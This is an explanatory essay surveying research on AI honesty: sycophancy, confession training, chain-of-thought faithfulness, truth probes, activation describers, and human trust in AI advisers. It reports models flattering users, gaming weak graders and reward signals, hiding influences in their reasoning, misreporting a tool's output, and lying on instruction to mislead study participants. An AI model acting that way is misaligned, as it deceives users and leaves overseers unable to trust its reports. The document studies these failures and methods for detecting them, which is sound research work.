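More recent figures suggest that sycophancy now varies a great deal by subject. In a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in May, Anthropic saw sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and singled out both subjects as exceptions to its general findings. Users have no quick way to discover that an answer on either subject was bad. That fits the approval formula, though people may also push harder for agreement about their marriage than about a spreadsheet.

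Some sycophancy occurs even though the model can tell which answer is better. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. They showed the first model the rival answer either as a user's objection or side by side with its own answer for a neutral comparison. All eight models were more likely to adopt the rival answer when it came as a user's objection. Objections with detailed reasoning were more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer, and a casual "I think the answer is C" was often more persuasive than a formal critique.

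The rival answer was right in about half the cases, so switching to it was often correct. But the two presentations had the same content and differed only in what the user appeared to want. A person consulting an oracle could therefore hide their own opinion, or ask for a comparison in a fresh conversation.

Asking a model whether it flatters people is much less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with how they actually behaved. When the researchers described a situation and asked directly, the models almost always denied being sycophantic. Across all the behaviours tested, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. Even then, the models seemed to be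 drawing on general knowledge about AI assistants, since their answers about assistants in general predicted their behaviour almost as well.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Graders can also teach a model to bluff even when the user has expressed no opinion. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) mentions the company's earlier finding that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

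Such datasets work like the scoring rule in the bypass example when wrong answers lose no points. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the others. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average but makes 30 false statements. Developers who choose between two versions by this score will keep the one that guesses.

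A large enough penalty for wrong answers would reverse this, but only where the grader can recognise them. Graders can't tell a guess from knowledge on a question that nobody can check. Earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite also found that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. A model could therefore learn to admit when it doesn't know the answer to any question its developers can score, and still guess on the ones they can't. Users who saw it admit ignorance on the first kind could easily assume that it knew the answers it gave on the second.

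### A separate report that earns a reward only for honesty

OpenAI has tried to let models be honest without losing the reward for a pleasing answer. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a test and then admits it, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

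OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Most of these failures seemed to come from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

The confession's grader can be fooled too, so the method needs some reason for honesty to pay. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give one. Suppose a hard programming task leaves a model with a 10% chance of passing by honest work and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking it pays better. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so, and a grader can easily confirm the admission. Honesty earns more in the confession whenever

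h > d

where h is the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission and d is the chance that it accepts a false denial. If a denial works half the time, an admission only has to succeed more often than that.

One experiment supports this reasoning. A model had to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that counted badly graded it. The first model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader missed more and more of the violations. The same grader scored the first model's confessions, yet these became more accurate over the same period, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

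Word counts are a favourable case, because anyone can verify the admission by counting. A commenter on a forum copy of the post by Barak and colleagues described a less favourable case, in which the tampering is so subtle that the grader would notice it only once in a thousand times, and so complicated that the grader would misunderstand an honest explanation 5% of the time. Then h is 95% and d is 99.9%, so the model does better by saying nothing or by admitting to something trivial. The commenter expected an AI there to say whatever a person would have said after looking at the easy signals, which is what the human simulator does.

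In reply, the OpenAI researchers described plans to give the grader more computing time than the model it judges and to penalise omissions heavily. Both changes would lower d. They also hoped training could make honesty in confessions automatic. Another commenter suggested building tasks with hidden opportunities to cheat, so developers know what an honest confession should contain even if an ordinary grader would miss the cheating. This approach resembles the trusted operator in the vault and has the same limit.

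There is some evidence that training models to admit some things can lead them to admit others that the training didn't cover. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then also admitted to hidden objectives. The paper proposes a different safeguard, putting the honest personality in a removable set of extra weights. These are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so that honesty training can't alter its normal behaviour.

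A model's confession isn't proof of a fault, even when it seems to go against the model's interest. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, confessed to four faults that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Neither family had gone through OpenAI's training, and there were only 40 questions per fault. But the Llama figures show that a model can confess because the question seems to invite it.

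A confession is also about whether the answer followed instructions, and only indirectly about the world. If an oracle described a fragile bank reassuringly, it might truthfully report in its confession that it had covered every topic requested. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer people's questions honestly and still not reveal what they didn't know to ask about. On a question no evaluator can check, an admission can give people something specific to investigate, but they can conclude little from the absence of one.

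### Telling a model how good its grader is

Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues introduced in August 2026, leaves the faulty grades in place and describes the fault to the model. In their arithmetic experiment, the descriptions reduced how often a model accepted a user's wrong sum. The model seems to have used the content of the descriptions, because when the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the grader, it accepted 47.6% of wrong sums, about the same as with no description. It had accepted 47.4% before any training, so the method reduced a habit that the model already had.

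In their other experiment, on political bias, they trained a small Llama model on articles written from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, with each article labelled by its slant. They then asked the model for articles under the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, and may have favoured its style.

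In both experiments the model had to extrapolate to a description it had never seen in training. Developers of an oracle might try the same with expertise. They could label some grades as a novice's and others as a specialist's, then ask for the answer that a perfectly informed grader would reward. The researchers could check the extrapolation in the experiments by adding the numbers themselves. To test it on harder material, developers could choose questions whose answers they know and withhold information from the graders, but this would only cover gaps in knowledge that somebody can already fill.

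## Measurements of what models report against what they compute

A grader sees only what a model writes, but researchers can sometimes trace the computation behind an answer and compare it with the model's explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, when it adds 36 and 59.

### How a model adds two numbers

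The model reaches 95 along two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation again for this longer conversation and found the same two pathways, not the carrying method the model had described.

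Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to add through adjustments to its weights during training, and any method that produced the right sums would do. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. Its reply is therefore a little like the human simulator's in the vault, since it reports what a person would have done. But nothing suggests that the model compared two accounts and picked the more acceptable one. It may have no access to its own pathways.

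A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer. The schoolbook account of addition is correct and easy to check, but it isn't faithful. That hardly matters to someone who only wants the sum, but it does to someone who wants to know what else the model will do. Nobody could have foreseen from the account of carrying the 1 that the "6 plus 9" step also operates when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of a certain journal. The journal's volumes are counted from 1959, so the model predicts 1995 as the year. When the researchers replaced that step with "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

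Such traces are hard to get. The method gave the researchers satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also trace a simplified stand-in for the model, so they have to confirm the more important steps by altering the real model, as they did with the citation.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation given afterward, because the model uses its earlier words to compute later ones, so the text can be part of the process it describes.

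A model's written reasoning can still mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches each kind of failure with a test. A model may settle on an answer before it starts to write and then compose a justification, so researchers introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may also need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words describe something else. To detect this, researchers cut or alter the text and check whether the answers get worse as they should. Finally, a model could hide information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing the text should make the answer worse.

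Most of the published figures come from planted influences. A researcher puts a multiple-choice question to a model twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The score is

admission rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switched answers)

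Answers that didn't switch are excluded, because the model has no influence to report. The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that experiment found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported the influence in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was also longer than the faithful reasoning, so readers can't treat detail as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

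Young then tried the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, which suggests that developers have some influence over it. The rate for hints that invited sycophancy was among the lowest, at 53.9%.

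A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the admission. A simpler possible explanation is that short answers leave out nearly all of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an admission. Young had earlier applied three automatic methods of judging this to the same 10,276 switched answers, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophantic hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too wide to be explained by the choice of method.

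Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the hint's content than on the model. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An oracle AI that did the same would warn its users about bad advice it had received but rarely tell them where its good ideas came from.

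Hint tests also don't detect influences that no researcher planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, citing their lengths, and "yes" again when the question is reversed, citing their tributaries. Something other than the stated arguments, perhaps a leaning towards "yes", must have determined at least one of the answers. Models that reason at length did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

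The trend in the newest models is mixed, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models, while OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Monitorability is a lower standard than faithfulness. A supervisor who only wants to catch an agent deleting files can use incomplete reasoning as long as it mentions the files, but a person who wants to learn from an oracle needs the reasoning to include the part that explains the answer.

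### Probes that look for truth

Researchers can bypass a model's words altogether with a probe. In its simplest form, a probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of their products and b is a constant. To build a probe for truth, researchers run the model on statements that people have marked true or false, and adjust w and b until p is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. They can then read off p for a new statement, whatever the model says about it.

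The labels bring back the problem of the vault, because the probe might have learned to recognise what people believe. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that needs no labels. They wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations for both versions. If the probe gives the two versions the values p₁ and p₂, training minimises the average of

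(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the two values add up to nearly 1, as the probabilities of opposite answers should. The second is small when the lower value is close to 0, which favors confident answers. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and values of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

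The method recovered accurate information from activations even when the models' outputs were unreliable, and because it used no labels, it couldn't simply copy human labelers' mistakes. But the formula contains nothing specific to truth. A probe that reverses every verdict has the same loss, so researchers need another way to tell which end of the scale means "true".

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2023. If each question comes with the opinion of a character called Alice, a probe that gives 1 to the version Alice agrees with and 0 to the other has a loss of exactly zero, even if Alice is usually wrong. In their experiments, the method picked up such a character's opinion instead of the right answer. An oracle trained on human writing would represent the opinions of many people, and each person's opinions are consistent enough to give a probe a low loss.

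In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise, so they knew when a model's output would be false. Probes could usually read the right answer from the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. But this setup favours the probe, because training a model to give right answers in one setting and wrong answers in another makes it useful for the model to compute both. A model whose training never required the right answer might not compute it.

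Later work, which *Split Personality Training* summarises, found that large language models represent truth and falsehood in a way that a simple weighted sum of their activations can separate. Probes can also detect some flattery. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) trained a probe to distinguish answers that a user's stated preference had swayed from answers it hadn't. Given one of each, the probe would rank the swayed answer higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They measured this on the same examples they used to train the probe, so the figure for new examples is probably lower.

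A probe produces a single number for a question somebody chose in advance. That might be enough for the owner of the vault, but a doctor who wants to know why a new drug works can't list every possible mechanism and train a probe for each.

### Models trained to describe activations

Some researchers have therefore trained language models to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built models that answer written questions about another model's activations. This report calls such models "describers" to avoid confusion with an oracle AI, which answers questions about the world.

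A question to the describer contains placeholder symbols. At an early layer, the researchers take an activation list v from the model under study and add it to the describer's own list h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists, in the geometric sense. The division rescales v so that it is as strong as h. From there on, the describer processes the foreign activations along with the words of the question.

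Karvonen and colleagues trained their describers on about a million examples. In some, the task was to identify the instructions the other model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Another AI model had generated these examples. Others asked yes-or-no questions like "Is this review positive?", with answers taken from existing collections of labelled texts. In the largest group, the task was to supply the words just before or after the activations, which a program could look up.

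The tests were harder because the answers weren't in the text. One came from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. In the later version of this test, with 20 such models, the describer named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier technique for reading activations. With a model secretly following a coded instruction, the describer was right 59% of the time, against 52%.

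In a third test, the researchers trained a model on facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food or board game. Given only the activations for a person's name, the describers for three open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained describers. The describer for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The open models, however, correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Some of the missing knowledge may not be in the activations for a name until the model is asked about it. Still, asking the model was far more effective than reading its activations for facts like these.

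Jakkli and colleagues had more trouble when they tried the published describers on ordinary reasoning. Almost half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often made up. While one model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the describer reported that the model was considering the letters of the word "BANANA". When the describer was asked what answer a model was about to give to a sum, its response tended to be 10 or 12, whatever the sum.

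One of their experiments tested whether the describer used anything in the activations beyond the nearby words. They gave a model problems with a piece of information missing, and at certain points they inserted the exact words it had written for the complete versions. The words were then the same in both versions, but the model's state should have differed because only one version lacked information. The describer gave both versions the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing. A person who relied on it would have received a plausible commentary on the visible text, which is what a human simulator provides.

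*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these faults to the training questions. Many were about details that the activations may not have contained, so training rewarded guessing. The team replaced them with questions about the next part of the other model's reasoning, chosen so that the preceding text alone wouldn't reveal the answer. This and some further changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means guessing. They also found that some earlier failures came from the way people scored the answers. On one sycophancy test, the original describer nearly always said "No" and got half the cases right, but it leaned more towards "Yes" in the sycophantic cases than in the others.

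The describers still often produce false descriptions. One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight replies agree. In the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only about a fifth of cases then had an answer. The remedy works when errors vary from one reply to the next, but not when a describer has learned a wrong word for something, because it will use that word all ten times.

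### Descriptions that must restore the activation

The training questions also limit what describers can learn. Researchers can include only questions whose answers they can find another way, such as from the instructions a model received. For other questions, they have to hope the skill carries over.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove this limit. Their system has two parts, both copies of the model under study. A describer turns an activation list h into a few short passages of English. A reconstructor then sees only the passages and produces ĥ, its best guess at the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making |h − ĥ|² small, and the researchers report

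share recovered = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average activation list. A reconstructor that always guessed m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody has to supply a correct description at this stage, because the activation itself serves as the answer key.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a program that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 as the result without mentioning the discrepancy, which gave the user a false impression of where the number came from. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the program ran, and a trace of the kind used for 36 + 59 confirmed this.

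But descriptions can score well on reconstruction without being readable English, let alone true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up, because the two parts had developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the describer on summaries in ordinary prose. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being prompted to read a passage and imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" where the passage stopped. The researchers admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. During the main training, they also penalised the describer for drifting too far from where it had started.

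The describer has the same translation problem, because its vocabulary comes from a guess, in human terms, about how a model thinks. If the model under study represents a regularity that nobody has named, the describer can approximate it with familiar words, leave it out or start using familiar words as a code for it. The researchers found little sign of a code, because paraphrasing the passages or translating them into French barely reduced the score. They couldn't rule out that some information is "unverbalizable", and the 20% to 40% that the reconstructor fails to recover might include some of it.

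Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, just as a diner who asks for "the French waiter" may get the right man even though he is Belgian. For a text about Korean history, the describer's output included the false detail that the text named a particular royal chronicle, but that detail pointed the reconstructor towards the right subject.

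The reconstructor is only a weak check on such claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions what people can learn about each claim from a score for the whole description. Fraser-Taliente's team trusts broad themes more than details, and trusts a claim more when it recurs at several points in a text.

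It is unclear whether further training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training on Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that, with smaller open models, descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for how well it identifies the whole range of activations that would fit it, rather than one best guess. This kept most of the usefulness and slowed the growth in invented detail.

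*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that a describer can extract knowledge a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of an old book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every way of phrasing the question, Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The model held the information but couldn't use it to answer a direct question. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone, so in this case people could have learned the same things by asking that model instead.

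The same study shows that the reward can make descriptions less useful to people. Descriptions became more accurate about the period of a book early in training and then less accurate, even as the reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions have limited space, so details that help rebuild an activation can displace those an investigator wants. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that a judge could verify and penalising those it could refute. A little of this training made the descriptions more accurate, but more of it made them vague and heavily hedged, much like the answers of an oracle that has learned to say "undetermined".

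Long training did not make their describers better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. That depends on what the model would have done without the hint, and the activations may not contain that information. If so, no description of the activations could fully explain why the model answered as it did.

### Facts that the researchers already knew

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers needed to know the answer in advance so they could score the result. They planted the hint, chose the secret word or knew when the book was written. But a method that finds a planted word 21% or even 94% of the time has been shown to work only on things that people can name and plant. It may not work on knowledge that nobody could plant.

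Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced a small version of this difficulty when they asked whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Nobody can look up what the model suspects, so they checked whether the descriptions changed with the circumstances. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. The rate also moved in the expected direction when the researchers directly adjusted the activations associated with being tested. These results support comparing suspicion between two situations, but they don't measure how strong it is in either. In one test the describer missed suspicions that the model had written down, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in a long text.

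Descriptions have also led to a discovery that people could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions focused on Russian well before anything in the message hinted at it, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They searched it and found English translations of foreign questions paired with answers that someone had forgotten to translate.

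That discovery was possible because the cause was a human mistake, written in ordinary language in a file they could open. If a describer reported that an oracle had based its advice on an unfamiliar property of proteins, people would have no such file to search and would have to try the idea out, as chess players have done with concepts researchers extracted from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

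## Experiments with people who learn from or are misled by AI

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It plays better than any person, so its activations may contain ideas new to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas and teach them to four of the world's best players. Nobody had planted these ideas in AlphaZero, and the researchers didn't know in advance what they would find.

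### From activations to chess puzzles

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations and settling on one line of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that it often prefers a line because some concept is more (or less) present there than in the alternatives. They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, as it does for a simple probe. They therefore looked for a list of weights v such that

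v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ holds the activations for a position on the chosen line and z⁻ those for the matching position on a worse line. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the sign.) Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which sets most of the weights to zero. No step requires a person to name the concept.

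In an earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled, such as which pieces are on the board. The condition held in 73% to 100% of new cases, depending on the kind of concept.

To find more advanced concepts, they used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then filtered the candidate concepts twice. One filter, which removed 97.6% of them, tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

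To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each concept's vector v from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce, then from patterns in those that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 in 1,000 candidates passed both filters. The novelty test compares games rather than players' knowledge, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely use could still pass.

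### What four grandmasters learned

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

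| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the improvement it reports fits 16.) Overall, the share of solved puzzles rose from 25% to 46%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula those counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper's figure suggests.

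One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, then retreats it to e3. The pawn move looks harmless but weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

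Schut and colleagues found it hard to put the concept into words. Their best description is that it exploits tactical weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, which would not help anyone find the bishop move. They point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. They avoided this problem by teaching the concept with examples.

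The teaching seems to have failed in another case, where the concept involved valuing space on the board above extra pieces. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected a similar one in the final test because it let Black try to hold on to an extra pawn. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. This counted as a failure, so their scores may understate how much they understood.

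### What the chess study leaves open

No grandmaster took both tests without the teaching in between, or studied random AlphaZero positions instead of the chosen ones. The experiment with the young program did include such a comparison, so the evidence that it learned specific concepts is stronger than the evidence that the grandmasters did. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might start looking for strange moves without having learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard already look for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

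The study shows that people can probably learn some of what a superhuman system knows, but not what share of it, because the researchers filtered out concepts that they couldn't teach to another program. Not all of the discarded 97.6% were unteachable, however. The paper attributes the loss to the search for an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know the concept, so many candidates may have been dropped because the earlier versions already knew them, not because they were too difficult. A concept that an earlier version of the same program can learn could also still baffle a person.

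The scoring relied on AlphaZero as well. If the program had a blind spot, a grandmaster who picked it up would have scored higher. This matters little in chess, because game results independently show that AlphaZero is the stronger player. An oracle AI that taught economists its ideas about pension reform would have no such record, so testing whether they now agreed with it would not show whether they had learned something true.

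Evidence from other fields is thinner, but one experiment has the comparison group that the chess study lacks. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) follows groups of eight people through several generations, each learning from the one before. In 15 chains, the first learners could watch machines that had discovered a strategy of deliberately accepting losses, while in 15 others people learned only from people. The chains that started with machines earned more in the first generation and still did in the fourth, although the gap seems to have narrowed. The researchers also counted how many players could describe the strategy. It may have survived partly because "accept a loss now to gain more later" is much easier to put into words than the bishop move.

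*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. We cannot observe how they would have played without those programs, but they improved in ordinary competition rather than on a set of 12 puzzles.

In medicine, experts have taken the earlier step of recognising a model's concepts. *Glyph* (2026) extracts concepts from AI models trained on clinical data. It used radiologists' reports to interpret 52.5% of the concepts from a model that reads medical images. One of them responded to badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Radiologists already had words for this, so they recognised the concept but had not yet learned a new one from the model.

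### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

The grandmasters saw the solution to every practice puzzle, but people who consult an AI often never find out whether its answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested how much this matters.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, for example whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They got about half right, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer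 every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants found out the correct answer after each conversation.

| Share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
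| Sure of their answer and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Sure of their answer and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People clearly learned which advisers to distrust when they got feedback, but four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference without it (the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance). Advisers that had been right half the time persuaded 80% of unsure participants who got feedback and 88% of those who didn't.

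The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because in those conversations the model argued for a false answer against people who were, on average, 95% confident of the true one. Jones and colleagues present the figure as evidence that people learn to trust helpful models, but here the trust people had gained from four correct answers helped the model mislead them. An oracle could mislead people in the same way if it answered truthfully whenever they could check and otherwise told them what they would accept. Feedback on the easy questions would then make its false answers to hard ones more convincing.

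Participants in the first experiment also couldn't tell a mistaken adviser from a dishonest one. They rated it about equally likely that the adviser that was always wrong had made errors (5.7 on a seven-point scale) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The model could have answered correctly, so the second explanation was true. A person who assumes an honest mistake might ask the adviser to check its work, which wouldn't help here.

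The setting probably exaggerates how easily people are persuaded. Participants had no money at stake, most were students, and the questions were puzzles they had little reason to care about. The models also lied on instruction, whereas an ordinary assistant argues for the answer it would give anyway. But in the third experiment, a bare message saying "The correct answer is" persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for a conversation. This suggests that something in the conversations was changing participants' minds, and that they weren't simply accepting whatever appeared on the screen.

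### True claims, flattery and human advisers

People could often trust the outcome of a good conversation if true claims were easier to defend than false ones, but Jones and colleagues found that true claims had only a weak advantage. In the conversations where an adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison, the models persuaded people of 81% of true answers and 71% of false ones. The gap was about one percentage point for someone who had been 50% confident beforehand and about 17 points for someone who had been 90% confident. People consult an oracle mostly about things they are unsure of, where the gap was small. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

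Even people who resisted false claims didn't learn to distrust the adviser making them. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones during the first four conversations. Yet by the fifth, they relied on the adviser that had always been wrong as much as on the one that had always been right. They seem to have been confident enough to reject a claim without being sure enough to decide that its source was unreliable.

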